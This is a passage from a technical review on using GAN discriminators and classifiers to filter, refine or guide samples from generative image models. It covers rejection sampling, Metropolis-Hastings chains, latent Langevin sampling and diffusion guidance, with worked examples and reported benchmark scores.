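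Later users also found modest gains. In *Self-Diagnosing GAN*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2021) applied DRS to a standard GAN, and the FID fell from 26.90 to 24.54 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and from 7.12 to 7.04 on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. They warn that filtering improves quality but reduces diversity, and may worsen a generator's bias against rare groups. Their CelebA measurements don't show a loss of diversity, since recall, the share of real images that resemble something the generator makes, stayed at 0.44. But a filter can't raise the number of bald men or people in hats if the generator hardly ever produces them.

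### A chain of comparisons

*Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks* argues that DRS's estimate of M is unreliable and that the offset γ produces the wrong distribution even when the discriminator is perfect. In a one-dimensional example with four peaks, the generator almost missed one peak, and DRS with the offset lost it entirely. The paper's alternative, the MH-GAN, needs neither M nor γ. It uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which compares each new sample with the current one rather than with the best possible one.

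A chain starts at some image x. The generator makes a candidate x′, and the chain moves there with probability

min(1, ratio(x′) / ratio(x)).

Otherwise it stays at x. After a fixed number of steps, the current image is the output. From B, which has a ratio of 1.2, a move to A is certain when the generator produces A, and a move to C happens one time in three when it produces C.

This gives the right mixture because moves in opposite directions balance. Suppose many chains are running, with 50% at A, 30% at B and 20% at C. The generator offers C half of the time, and a chain at A accepts it with probability 0.2, so 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5% of all chains move from A to C. The generator offers A a quarter of the time, and a chain at C always accepts it, so 0.2 × 0.25 × 1 = 5% move from C to A. The flows between the other pairs also cancel, so the shares stay the same.

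Such chains normally need a long run to reach the right distribution. The MH-GAN avoids this by starting each chain from a real training image, which already comes from the data distribution. If the chain never accepts a generated image, it restarts from a generated one so that it can't return the real image. To make such restarts rare, the experiments used 640 steps per output image, though most of the improvement came in the first 100. A more accurate discriminator slows the chain because it finds less overlap between real and generated images. As the discriminator improved, acceptance rates fell from over 20 per cent to 10 per cent.

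Neklyudov, Egorov and Vetrov (2018), in *Metropolis-Hastings View on Variational Inference and Adversarial Training*, also used the generator to propose candidates and the discriminator to accept or reject them. They reported better ImageNet scores for BigGAN, which was then a recent and much stronger model.

### Why the scores need calibration

Both filters depend on the ratios themselves, so miscalibrated scores distort their output. With the earlier scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 for A, B and C, a filter would output 84 per cent A, 14 per cent B and 2 per cent C. C would nearly disappear, much as it does with a cut-off.

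*Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks* measured how bad the scores of real discriminators are. For a set of N held-out images, let y be 1 for a real image and 0 for a generated one. The test statistic is

Z = Σ(y − D(x)) / √(Σ D(x)(1 − D(x))).

The numerator of Z is the number of real images minus the number the scores predict, and the denominator is the size of the difference expected from chance. Suppose 100 images all score 0.7 and only 50 of them are real. The scores predict 70 real images and the difference expected from chance is about 4.6, so Z is about −4.4. For a calibrated discriminator, Z should rarely fall outside −2 to 2. Over the first 60 passes through CIFAR-10, the raw discriminator's Z ranged from −77.57 to 48.98. After a correction fitted to held-out images, it ranged from −2.91 to 3.60.

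The correction made a clear difference to the samples. These are the Inception Scores for DCGAN, an early and fairly weak GAN:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 2.88 | 2.33 |
| DRS | 2.98 | 2.51 |
| DRS, calibrated | 3.07 | 2.87 |
| MH-GAN | 3.11 | 2.68 |
| MH-GAN, calibrated | 3.38 | 3.11 |

On CelebA, calibrated DRS beat the uncalibrated MH-GAN, so calibration mattered more there than the choice of algorithm. In a small test with a stronger GAN, five people looked for warped faces among 16 samples from each method. The results were consistent with the table. In 5 cases the plain generator's face was warped and the MH-GAN's was not, and the reverse never happened.

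Calibration has limits. Z compares totals, so scores that are too high for some images can cancel out scores that are too low for others. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) points to numerical evidence that ratios taken from a two-class classifier can be severely biased when the classes differ in size or the distributions overlap poorly. Using equal numbers of real and generated images fixes the first problem but does little for the second, because poor overlap leaves the correction with hardly any examples to learn from in the regions where it matters most.

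*Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) criticizes DRS and the MH-GAN for depending heavily on an optimal discriminator, which is hard to guarantee. *The Implicit Metropolis-Hastings Algorithm* (2019) assumes an imperfect discriminator and derives an upper bound on how far the chain's output can be from the data, which is a more realistic guarantee than exact recovery.

### Fixing the share of samples kept

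Anyone who uses these filters has to decide how many samples they can afford to lose. DRS handles this with γ and the MH-GAN with the length of the chain, and neither choice comes with a promise that the result is the best available for the money. Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*, start from the budget. The user fixes the share of samples to keep, and the acceptance probability is

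min(1, c × ratio / M),

where a simple search finds the constant c that gives the chosen share. They proved that no other acceptance rule with the same budget brings the output closer to the data. The result holds for every f-divergence, a large family of measures of the distance between distributions that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

In the three-image example, to keep the same 604 samples in 1,000, the capped rule always accepts A, accepts B with probability 0.85 and accepts C with probability 0.28. The output is 41 per cent A, 35 per cent B and 23 per cent C. B and C are in their correct proportion of three to two, and the only distortion is that A is too rare, because its acceptance probability is capped at 1. The offset γ changed all the proportions, which is why its output is further from the data, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.020 compared with 0.015 for the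 capped rule.

Verine and colleagues compared the methods on the 25 clusters, with each set to keep about 40 per cent of its samples. The capped rule raised the share of good points from 56 per cent to 92.5 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for both DRS and the MH-GAN. The lead is small, and the MH-GAN was allowed only two steps per sample, so we can conclude little about long chains. They also filtered the output of a strong diffusion model on CIFAR-10. Discarding half of the images lowered the FID from 1.97 to 1.58, and discarding three quarters lowered it only to 1.57.

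They also propose training the generator to work with the filter. A filter can remove bad images but can't supply missing ones, so it works best with a generator that covers the data broadly, even if that generator makes more mistakes. They fine-tuned BigGAN on CelebA to minimise the error that remains after filtering. With half of the samples kept in both cases, FID fell from 9.33 to 3.74. Recall rose from 58 to 65 per cent, while precision, the share of generated images that look like real ones, fell from 80 to 74 per cent.

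### Where the approach went

Filtering finished images works well for a GAN, which makes an image in one pass, but poorly for slower generators, because each rejected image wastes all the computation used to make it. In *LSRS*, Zheng and Li (2025) note that several well-known image models previously screened complete images with a classifier, and call this extremely inefficient. Much of the recent work therefore applies the test before the image is finished.

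One method works on a generator that builds an image from a coarse map to finer ones. A small scoring network, trained on real and generated maps, compares several candidates at each scale and keeps the one with the highest score. The scoring network has 4 million parameters, while the generator has 2 billion. It lowered the FID on ImageNet from 1.95 to 1.78 with 1 per cent more time, and to 1.66 with 15 per cent more. Always taking the best candidate is not strictly rejection sampling, and it is not guaranteed to restore the data distribution. However, it avoids rejection sampling's low acceptance rates, which lead people to choose such methods in practice, according to *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025).

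For diffusion models, *Diffusion Rejection Sampling* (Na, Kim and colleagues, 2024) moves the accept-or-reject decision to each denoising step, and *AC-Sampler* (Park, Sim and colleagues, 2026) runs a Metropolis-Hastings chain on partly denoised images. On CIFAR-10, the chain reduced the FID from 3.23 to 2.38 with slightly fewer network evaluations than the ordinary sampler. With so few sampling steps, Na and colleagues' method had an FID of 7.79, which was worse than using no filter.

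Other methods filter samples without a discriminator. *Jackpot* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the capped rule to train a language model on text written by a smaller model that needs less compute. The rule determines which word fragments count towards training. Both models compute the probability of each fragment, so the ratio does not have to be estimated. *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) passes each generated image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and discards images that change too much. *Diffusion Sampling Path Tells More* (Wang, Tang and Chang, 2025) identifies poor samples early from the path the diffusion model takes, without an outside score.

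Recent work in statistics and theory still uses the discriminator. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling*, use one to decide which guesses about hidden variables to accept when the exact probabilities can't be computed. Husain, De Bortoli and Nock (2026), in *Seasoning Generative Models for a Generalization Aftertaste*, prove that reweighting any generative model by a function of an optimal discriminator's output brings it closer to the data, as measured by the set of discriminators in use. The three-image table shows a specific case of this reweighting. Their analysis also supports using well-regularised discriminators, which fits the suspicion of Azadi and colleagues that a perfect one would overfit.

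### What the verdict changes

In DRS, the discriminator receives only finished images from the generator. The MH-GAN also scores the photograph that starts each chain, but never outputs it. In both, the score affects only whether an image is kept. It doesn't change the image or how the generator makes the next one, which still starts from a fresh random code. The same image can be kept one time and rejected another, because the decision also depends on a random number. The discriminator always gives C the same score, but C is kept only one time in five on average.

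## How can the discriminator guide the search for a better latent code?

The discriminator can help improve a flawed image, not just filter it out. Its score changes smoothly with the image, so it has a gradient, which gives the small change to the image that would raise the score fastest. GAN training uses this gradient to adjust the generator's weights. At inference time the weights are fixed, but the gradient can be used to adjust the latent code instead. In discriminator driven latent sampling (DDLS), Che and colleagues start from a random code and use the gradient to move it in many small steps towards codes that produce more realistic images.

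### An energy for images and an energy for codes

An optimal discriminator's logit d(x) is the logarithm of the density ratio, so multiplying the generator's distribution by e^d(x) gives the data distribution. Written as an energy, this is

E(x) = −log p_gen(x) − d(x).

The first term describes what the generator does, and the second corrects its errors. With an imperfect discriminator, the product p_gen(x)e^d(x) may not add up to 1, but dividing it by a constant fixes that without changing the gradient of the energy.

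Running Langevin dynamics on the image itself would fail for two reasons. The generator's distribution is implicit, so we can't compute p_gen(x) or its gradient. Images also have so many pixels that a chain would take extremely long to move from one kind of realistic image to another.

Che and colleagues avoid both problems by looking at rejection sampling from the other end. A generator always turns the same code into the same image, so rejecting an image amounts to rejecting the code behind it. In the three-image example, a quarter of the codes produce A, which has a ratio of 2, and half produce C, which has a ratio of 0.4. If every code counts in proportion to the ratio of its image, the codes for A make up half of the total and those for C a fifth, as in the data. In general, if codes come from a prior distribution p0(z) and a filter keeps each one with a probability proportional to e^d(G(z)),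 the surviving codes have the distribution

p_t(z) = p0(z) e^d(G(z)) / Z,

and its energy, up to a constant, is

E(z) = −log p0(z) − d(G(z)).

The unknown p_gen no longer appears. The prior is usually a bell curve with a known formula, and calculating d(G(z)) takes one pass through each network. A chain can sample from p_t directly, without rejecting anything, and in a much smaller space than that of the images. A typical GAN for the CIFAR-10 photographs has codes of 128 numbers, while each image has 3,072.

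According to the paper's main theorem, images generated from codes drawn from p_t have a distribution proportional to p_gen(x)e^d(x). This distribution is exactly the data distribution if the discriminator is optimal and the generator and the data cover the same set of images.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that each "image" is a single number. The prior is N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the generator simply copies the code, so G(z) = z. The data follow N(1, 1), so the generator's samples are on average too low by 1. The optimal logit is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

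d(x) = −(x − 1)²/2 + x²/2 = x − 1/2.

Up to a constant, the prior contributes z²/2 to the energy, so

E(z) = z²/2 − z + 1/2 = (z − 1)²/2.

That is the energy of N(1, 1), the data distribution. Exact rejection sampling would not work here because the ratio e^(x − 1/2) grows without limit and so has no maximum M.

The slope of the energy is z − 1. With a step size of 0.2, each Langevin step is

z_new = z − 0.1(z − 1) + 0.447n,

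where n is fresh noise from N(0, 1). From z = 0, the first step has a mean of 0.1. The mean is about 0.65 after ten steps and 0.995 after fifty. Without the noise, every chain would end at exactly 1.

The prior term is just as necessary. The discriminator's score rises by 1 for every unit increase in x, without limit, so a search that only maximized the score would never stop. The value x = 5 is about 90 times as probable under the data distribution as under the generator's, but it is still very rare in the data. The prior pulls the code back towards 0 more strongly the further out it goes, and this pull balances the discriminator's push at 1.

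The example also shows that steps of finite size introduce an error. The chain settles at a variance of 1.053 instead of 1 with a step size of 0.2, and at 1.005 with a step size of 0.02. Che and colleagues accept a small error of this kind and point out that adding a Metropolis-Hastings test to each step would remove it.

### Images the generator never learned to make

GANs often violate the theorem's requirement that the generator and the data cover the same images, because they tend to drop some kinds of image altogether. Searching among codes can't recover an image that no code produces. Suppose the generator in the example were G(z) = |z|, which never gives a negative number. About 16 per cent of the data are negative, and DDLS would produce none of them, even with an optimal discriminator.

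As a partial remedy, Che and colleagues add a little noise to the generator's output, one random number per pixel, and treat those numbers as part of the code. The generator can then in principle produce any image, and the chain can adjust pixels as well as the original code. This helps when the generator can already produce something close to the desired image. But if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, changing an output value from 0 to −1 requires a random number ten standard deviations from its mean, which is practically impossible under the prior.

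### How much the search helped

Che and colleagues first tested DDLS on the grid of 25 clusters, where it raised the share of good points to 98 per cent. Their comparison figures, 90 per cent for discriminator rejection sampling and 70 per cent for the generator alone, are identical to those Azadi and colleagues had published, so the three methods may not have used the same generators. Ansari, Ang and Soh (2020) provide better evidence in *Refining Deep Generative Models via Discriminator Gradient Flow*. They ran DDLS themselves on a generator that placed only 26.5 per cent of its points well, and DDLS raised this to 89.3 per cent.

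For photographs, Che and colleagues used existing GANs and ran chains of up to 1,000 steps. SN-GAN is a GAN that limits how steeply the discriminator's score can change.

| Data and generator | Measure | Generator alone | With DDLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SN-GAN | Inception Score | 8.22 | 9.09 |
| CIFAR-10, SN-GAN | FID | 21.7 | 15.42 |
| CIFAR-10, DCGAN | Inception Score | 2.88 | 3.68 |
| CelebA, DCGAN | Inception Score | 2.33 | 3.37 |
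| ImageNet, SN-GAN | Inception Score | 36.8 | 40.2 |

Both DCGAN results beat the calibrated MH-GAN, which reached 3.38 and 3.11. The FID on CIFAR-10 fell by 29 per cent, while rejection sampling had cut it by about 9 per cent for a different GAN. Calibration mattered a lot for the filters but made little difference here. Without it, SN-GAN still reached an Inception Score of 9.05 and an FID of 15.76.

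In 2020 the CIFAR-10 scores set a record for models that don't use category labels, but later models have beaten them. The diffusion model that Verine and colleagues filtered, for example, had an FID of 1.97 on CIFAR-10 before they discarded any images. The search also takes a lot of computation, since every step needs a forward and a backward pass through both networks.

### Moving a layer instead of the code

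Three related methods also use the discriminator's gradient to improve a sample. They differ in what they move and in what they can promise.

| Method | What moves | Random noise | Condition for exact recovery of the data distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDLS | Latent code | Yes | Optimal discriminator, shared coverage, endless tiny steps |
| Collaborative sampling | Activity in one layer of the generator | No | Optimal discriminator and an added accept-or-reject step |
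| Discriminator optimal transport | Latent code, or the image itself | No | Disputed |
| Discriminator gradient flow | Latent code | Optional | Exact simulation with an up-to-date density ratio |

A generator is a stack of layers, and its latent code is only the input to the first one. In collaborative sampling, Liu and colleagues choose a layer, adjust its activity in the direction that raises the discriminator's score, and run the remaining layers to get a new image. They repeat this, usually 20 to 50 times, until the score reaches a threshold such as the median score of real images. Adjusting the last layer makes small local changes, adjusting the code changes the overall shape of the image, and adjusting a middle layer gave the best balance. The method can also produce images that the generator could not have made from any code, because the adjusted activity doesn't have to correspond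 to one.

The discriminator may be a poor guide to such images, because it was not trained on them. When Liu and colleagues refined handwritten digits with an ordinary discriminator, the refinement added noise and failed to remove small flaws. They addressed this with "discriminator shaping", which alternates between refining samples and training the discriminator to tell the refined samples from real ones. They tested the method on eight clusters, two of which contained 90 per cent of the data, using a generator whose training they had stopped early. Rejection sampling and the MH-GAN removed most of the bad points but did not recover the distribution. Refinement improved the points and reached more clusters, and adding a final accept-or-reject step recovered all eight.

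Refinement also works when filtering has no other samples to choose from, as with a CycleGAN that makes only one zebra image from each photograph of a horse. Refining that image changed the stripes but not the background.

### Can optimal transport recover the data?

Optimal transport is the study of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, where moving probability costs the amount moved times the distance. Tanaka (2019), in *Discriminator optimal transport*, argues that a trained discriminator approximately encodes the cheapest way to turn the generator's distribution into the data. A sample y should move to the point x that minimises

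|x − y| − D(x)/K,

where D is the discriminator's raw score and K is the steepest rate at which it changes. The sample therefore looks for a high score, but pays for every unit of distance. Applied to pixels, this rule produced meaningless specks, like the ones people add to images to fool classifiers. Tanaka therefore applied it to the latent code, with D(G(z)) as the score. Twenty steps lowered the FID of an SN-GAN on CIFAR-10 from 20.74 to 15.78, but on ImageNet the FID fell only by about 1, from roughly 43.5. The discriminator did not have to come from the same GAN as the generator. One generator with an FID of 25.78 improved with each of the five discriminators Tanaka tried.

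Tanaka's theorem covers the ideal case, in which the optimal transport plan sends each point to a single destination. The rule then finds that destination, and the moved samples follow the data distribution. Che and colleagues give a counterexample in which the generator always produces −1 and the data always equal some positive number a. The score D(x) = x is optimal for this kind of transport whatever a is, so neither network contains any information about a. In Tanaka's rule, |x + 1| − x equals 1 for every x from −1 upwards, so all these points tie and the rule can't distinguish a from the others.

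This example is a little unfair, because the generator and the data don't overlap, and the theorem behind DDLS would not apply either. But the same problem arises in the earlier one-dimensional example, where they do overlap. If the generator follows N(0, 1), the score D(x) = x is optimal both for data from N(1, 1) and for data from N(2, 1), so a transport score does not identify the data distribution. The logit of an ordinary discriminator does, because it gives the density ratio. It is x − 1/2 in the first case and 2x − 2 in the second.

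Che and colleagues are therefore right about the ideal claim, and Tanaka concedes much of it in a footnote. The destination is guaranteed to be recoverable only if the cost is strictly convex, such as distance raised to a power slightly above 1. Plain distance is not strictly convex. Tanaka argues that the method makes only short moves, for which the two costs hardly differ. This may explain why the method works in practice, but it doesn't restore the guarantee.

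The argument also limits DDLS, which Che and colleagues apply to Wasserstein GANs, including the one they used for the 25 clusters. The discriminator in a Wasserstein GAN learns a transport score instead of a logit. If D(x) = x replaces the logit in the example, the energy is z²/2 − z and the chain settles on N(1, 1), even if the data follow N(2, 1). Che and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only an approximation for these networks.

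### Following a flow

Ansari and colleagues start from a measure of the distance between the samples and the data, and move every sample in the direction that reduces it fastest. In latent space, each step of their discriminator gradient flow is

z_new = z − η∇f′(e^(−d(G(z)))) + √(2ηγ) n,

where η is the step size, γ sets the amount of noise and f′ is the derivative of the function that defines the distance. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, f′ equals 1 − d(G(z)), so the code simply climbs the slope of the logit. The researchers show that the exact version of this flow is equivalent to DDLS, and that Tanaka's method is another special case.

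Unlike DDLS, the practical version relies on an outdated density ratio, because the ratio changes as the samples move but the discriminator still gives the ratio for the original samples. In the one-dimensional example, the slope of the original logit is 1 everywhere, so with a step size of 0.1 and no noise, every sample moves 0.1 to the right at each step. The samples reach the target distribution, N(1, 1), after ten steps, but after twenty they follow N(2, 1), which is as far from the target as where they started. Ansari and colleagues describe both the outdated ratio and the choice of when to stop as open problems, and warn that long runs may change an object's colour or orientation.

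Short runs lowered the FID of a strong GAN on CIFAR-10 from 14.10 to 9.62. The researchers also improved models that have no discriminator, by using one from a GAN and training a second network to correct for the difference between the two generators. This lowered the FID of Glow, a model built from reversible steps, from 100.5 to 79.0. On short strings of text, the flow turned "rarning" into "warning", though most of the refined strings still made little sense.

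All these methods need enough steps. Verine and colleagues gave optimal transport and gradient flow three steps each in their comparison on the 25 clusters. Optimal transport raised the share of good points from 55.8 per cent to only 58.5 per cent, and gradient flow to 56.0 per cent, while discriminator rejection sampling reached about 90 per cent in less time. Ansari and colleagues had obtained 89.5 per cent from gradient flow with their own settings, so the three-step test mainly shows that these methods are a poor choice when computing time is short.

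### Recent uses

*Outsourced Diffusion Sampling* (Venkatraman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea behind DDLS to any model that turns random noise z into an output f(z). For any positive score r(x), drawing z in proportion to p(z)r(f(z)) gives outputs in proportion to p(x)r(x). DDLS is the case where r is e^d. The paper's experiments instead take the score from a classifier or a reward model, a network trained to predict which images people prefer.

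A second generative model can replace the slow chain. It learns to produce good codes directly, by trying codes and receiving the scores of the resulting images. In one test of generating faces from descriptions such as "a bald man with a black beard", the average reward was −1.52 for the plain generator, −0.62 for a gradient-guided chain, which sometimes got stuck, and 1.23 for the learned sampler. However, the learned sampler makes the search faster because the judge is used only during training, as in an ordinary GAN.

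*Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025) uses the same kind of learned sampler to search for solutions that score well and satisfy constraints. Researchers also still develop discriminator-guided chains. Venkatraman and colleagues cite WL-GAN, a 2025 method for sampling in a GAN's latent space. Other recent work returns to selection with an adversarially trained judge. *AdaGen* (2026) reuses its judge to choose among repeated attempts, which lowered one image model's FID from 2.28 to 2.07.

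### What the discriminator reads

DDLS uses the discriminator's output to change the latent code that produces the next image, whereas rejection sampling uses it only to decide whether to keep an image.

1. The generator turns the current code z into an image x.
2. The discriminator scores x, and a backward pass through it gives the slope of the score for each pixel.
3. A backward pass through the generator converts this into a slope for each number in the code.
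4. The sampler adds the pull of the prior and some noise, and moves the code.

The slope that reaches the code is ∇_z d(G(z)) = Jᵀ∇_x d(x), where J describes how each pixel responds to each number in the code. The generator supplies J, and the discriminator supplies ∇_x d(x), which depends only on the image. Because the discriminator never receives the code, two very different codes that produce the same image would get the same score. The prior term does depend on the code, but it is a fixed formula that pulls every code towards the centre of the bell curve, whatever the image looks like. Collaborative sampling changes the activity of an inner layer, but its discriminator also receives only the finished image.

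A judge can also read an internal representation. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) gives its energy model compressed codes instead of pixels and runs a short Langevin chain on them, which it describes as efficient but biased. *Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently* (2025) uses a similar method in a language model that does some of its reasoning in vectors instead of words. An energy function evaluates the current step's vector together with the question and the earlier steps, and Langevin dynamics revises the vector to lower its energy. The energy measures how consistent the step is, not whether the vector came from outside the system or was generated by it.

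## How do classifiers and discriminators steer a diffusion model at each step?

A diffusion model builds an image over tens or hundreds of steps, and a judge can influence every step. In a GAN, which makes an image in one pass, the judge can score the image only afterward.

### Noise and the score function

A diffusion model learns by undoing damage to images. In training, the developers take an image x₀, pick a noise level t at random, and mix the image with Gaussian noise n:

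x_t = αx₀ + σn, where α² + σ² = 1.

α is close to 1 at low noise levels and close to 0 at the highest, where almost nothing of the image is left. The network receives x_t and t and predicts n, and training reduces the squared error. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8, α is 0.6, σ is 0.8 and the noise for that pixel is 0.5. The noisy pixel is then 0.88, and if the network predicts 0.5, it can recover the original 0.8. It usually can't predict the noise exactly, because many combinations of image and noise give the same x_t. The best prediction is the average of all the noises that could have produced x_t.

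Generation runs in the other direction. The sampler starts from pure noise, and at each step it removes a little of the noise the network predicts. Many samplers also add a smaller amount of fresh noise.

Divided by −σ, the prediction estimates ∇log p_t(x), the slope of the log probability of noisy images at level t. This slope is called the score function and is unrelated to the scores that judges give. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that it indicates how to nudge samples towards more likely regions. For a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the score function is −x, so a sample at 2 gets a pull of −2 and one at −1 gets a pull of +1. The score function is also minus the slope of the energy, so generation resembles Langevin dynamics, except that the noise level falls during the run.

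A judge can steer this process because the slope of its output with respect to the noisy image can be added to the diffusion model's own slope at each step. Any other function with a slope with respect to the noisy image can be used in the same way.

### Classifier guidance

GAN users had long been able to trade variety for quality by drawing latent codes only from near the center of a normal distribution. Diffusion models had no equivalent, and adding less noise during sampling made the images blurry. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) used a classifier to make this tradeoff possible in diffusion models.

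By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image given the label "dog" is p(x)p(dog|x)/p(dog). The last term doesn't depend on the image, so it disappears from the slope:

∇log p(x|dog) = ∇log p(x) + ∇log p(dog|x).

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, and the classifier supplies the second. Suppose each image is a single number, dogs follow N(1, 1), cats follow N(−1, 1), and both are equally common. Without added noise, the score function for all images together is −x + tanh x, where tanh x rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The slope of the classifier's log probability for "dog" is 1 − tanh x. Their sum is 1 − x, which is the score function for dogs alone. The classifier's term is large when an image looks like a cat and close to zero when it is clearly a dog.

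The classifier has to work on noisy images, so it is trained on them. In *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026), the network takes the noisy image and the time as inputs, and its loss averages over all noise levels. Each sampling step then has three parts.

1. The diffusion model takes the current noisy image and gives a mean μ and a variance Σ for the next, slightly cleaner one.
2. The classifier takes the same noisy image, and a backward pass gives g, the slope of the log probability of the desired class.
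3. The sampler shifts the mean by sΣg and draws the next image from around the new mean.

The number s is the guidance scale. Dhariwal and Nichol first used a scale of 1 with a model trained without labels. The classifier assigned the finished images a probability of about 50 per cent for the right class, but the images did not look like that class to a person. A larger scale fixed this and raised the probability to nearly 100 per cent.

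Multiplying the slope by s is equivalent to raising the classifier's probability to the power s. An image with a dog probability of 0.9 normally counts 1.5 times as much as one with 0.6, but at a scale of 10 it counts about 58 times as much. In the example with dogs and cats, a scale of 10 moves the peak of the dogs from 1 to about 1.65 and narrows the distribution. The samples are easier to tell from cats, but less typical of dogs and less varied.

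The results for ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels follow this pattern. As before, precision measures quality and recall measures variety.

| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | None | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
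| Trained with labels | None | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

The best guided diffusion model had an FID of 4.59, beating the 6.95 of BigGAN-deep, the leading GAN of the time, which had a recall of only 0.28. BigGAN-deep's pictures of tench, a kind of fish, tended to include a person holding the fish, while the diffusion model also produced the fish alone. Even with 25 steps instead of 250, the guided model had an FID of 5.44.

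With an exact classifier, a scale of 1 should turn the model trained without labels into the model trained with them, which has an FID of 10.94. Instead, the FID rose to 33.03 (second row of the table). The classifier's probabilities may have been reasonable, but their gradient was probably a poor estimate of the true one.

This classifier estimates whether an image shows a dog, not whether the image is real. It was trained on real photographs with added noise and no generated images, so it could give a top score to a dog with five legs. For future work, Dhariwal and Nichol suggested training a classifier to predict whether a sample comes from the data or from the model.

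### Discriminator guidance

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained such a judge in *Refining Generative Process with Discriminator Guidance in Score-based Diffusion Models*. They leave the trained diffusion model unchanged and use it to generate about as many images as the training set contains. Then they add noise to the real and generated images at every noise level, and train a discriminator to tell them apart, giving it the noise level as an input. Training is more stable than in a GAN because the diffusion model stays fixed, so the two networks are not trained against each other.

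As in DDLS, adding the optimal discriminator's logit d(x) to the log probability of the model gives the log probability of the data. The same holds for the slopes:

∇log p_data(x) = ∇log p_model(x) + ∇d(x).

The sampler can therefore correct the model's score function by adding the logit's slope to it.

In the earlier example of a generator that follows N(0, 1) when the data follow N(1, 1), the logit is x − 1/2 and its slope is 1. The model's score function is −x, and adding 1 turns it into 1 − x, which is correct for the data. After mixing with noise, the model's samples still follow N(0, 1), but the data follow N(α, 1), so the slope of the logit, and therefore the correction, is α. The discriminator needs to know the noise level because the sampler should add 0.5 when α is 0.5 and almost nothing in nearly pure noise.

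Discriminator guidance also has a weight w, and its correct value is 1. In the example, a weight of 1 gives N(1, 1), and a weight of 2 overshoots to N(2, 1). Using a different weight makes sense only to compensate for an imperfect network. The classifier's scale has no single correct value, and users can raise it to favour typical members of a class.

The method set records on every dataset that Kim and colleagues tried.

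| Data | FID of the model alone | FID with discriminator guidance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.03 | 1.77 |
| CelebA, 64 × 64 | 1.90 | 1.34 |
| FFHQ (faces), 64 × 64 | 2.39 | 1.98 |
| ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 2.27 | 1.83 |

The ImageNet model already used class guidance, which had left it with too little variety. Adding the discriminator raised recall from 0.57 to 0.64 and lowered precision from 0.83 to 0.78, bringing both closer to the values for a set of real photographs (0.66 and 0.75). Unlike a classifier, a discriminator can push towards more variety, because the density ratio is high for images that the model makes too rarely.

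For CIFAR-10, training the discriminator took 10 minutes on one type of graphics processor and generating its examples took an hour, compared with 480 hours for the diffusion model. The discriminator trained quickly partly because most of it was already trained. For the models that work on pixels, Kim and colleagues froze Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier and trained only a small network on top of it. The features the classifier had learned for naming objects were also useful for detecting generated images.

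Guidance also avoids the waste of rejection sampling, since the user keeps the image from every run. It helps less when the sampler takes very few steps, because the main errors then come from step size rather than the score function. Unlike a GAN's discriminator, this one evaluates noisy images that exist only during sampling, though that alone doesn't settle whether a noisy image counts as an internal state.

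### Trained on values, used for slopes

A discriminator is trained to output accurate values, but guidance uses only the gradients of those values. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) proved in *Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models* that a discriminator with a loss arbitrarily close to zero can still move the samples arbitrarily far from the data.

A small ripple is enough. Suppose that the discriminator in the one-dimensional example learned the logit

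x − 1/2 + 0.01 sin(1000x).

This is never wrong by more than 0.01, and a filter based on it would work almost perfectly. But its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11 when it should always be 1.

Such ripples come from overfitting. A discriminator that memorises its examples gives each real image a high value and each generated image a low one, so if the two kinds lie close together, the value must change steeply between them. The problem therefore gets worse as the diffusion model improves. To address it, Verine and colleagues add a second loss term that compares the discriminator's slope with the correction the diffusion model needs. They calculate a target for this term from the noise added to each training image, as in ordinary diffusion training.

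| Data | Model alone | Standard discriminator guidance | With the slope loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | 1.94 | 1.91 |
| FFHQ | 2.54 | 2.42 | 2.41 |
| AFHQv2 (animal faces) | 2.57 | 2.47 | 2.44 |

These FIDs weaken the case for discriminator guidance in general more than the proofs do. On CIFAR-10, the standard method improved the FID by 0.02, whereas Kim and colleagues had reported 0.26. Even the new method's gain of 0.05 is smaller than the effect of the random seeds, since Kim and colleagues measured 2.03 for a model whose developers had reported 1.97. The slope loss also makes each training step take more than three times as long. Discriminator guidance probably helps, but how much depends heavily on the details.

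Classifiers have the same weakness. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. Adversarial attacks exploit this by following the gradient to find a change too small for a person to see that alters the classifier's prediction. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, observed that classifier guidance also follows a classifier's gradient and can be interpreted as an adversarial attack. They raised the possibility that this is why it scores well on FID and the Inception Score, since both measures rely on a classifier.

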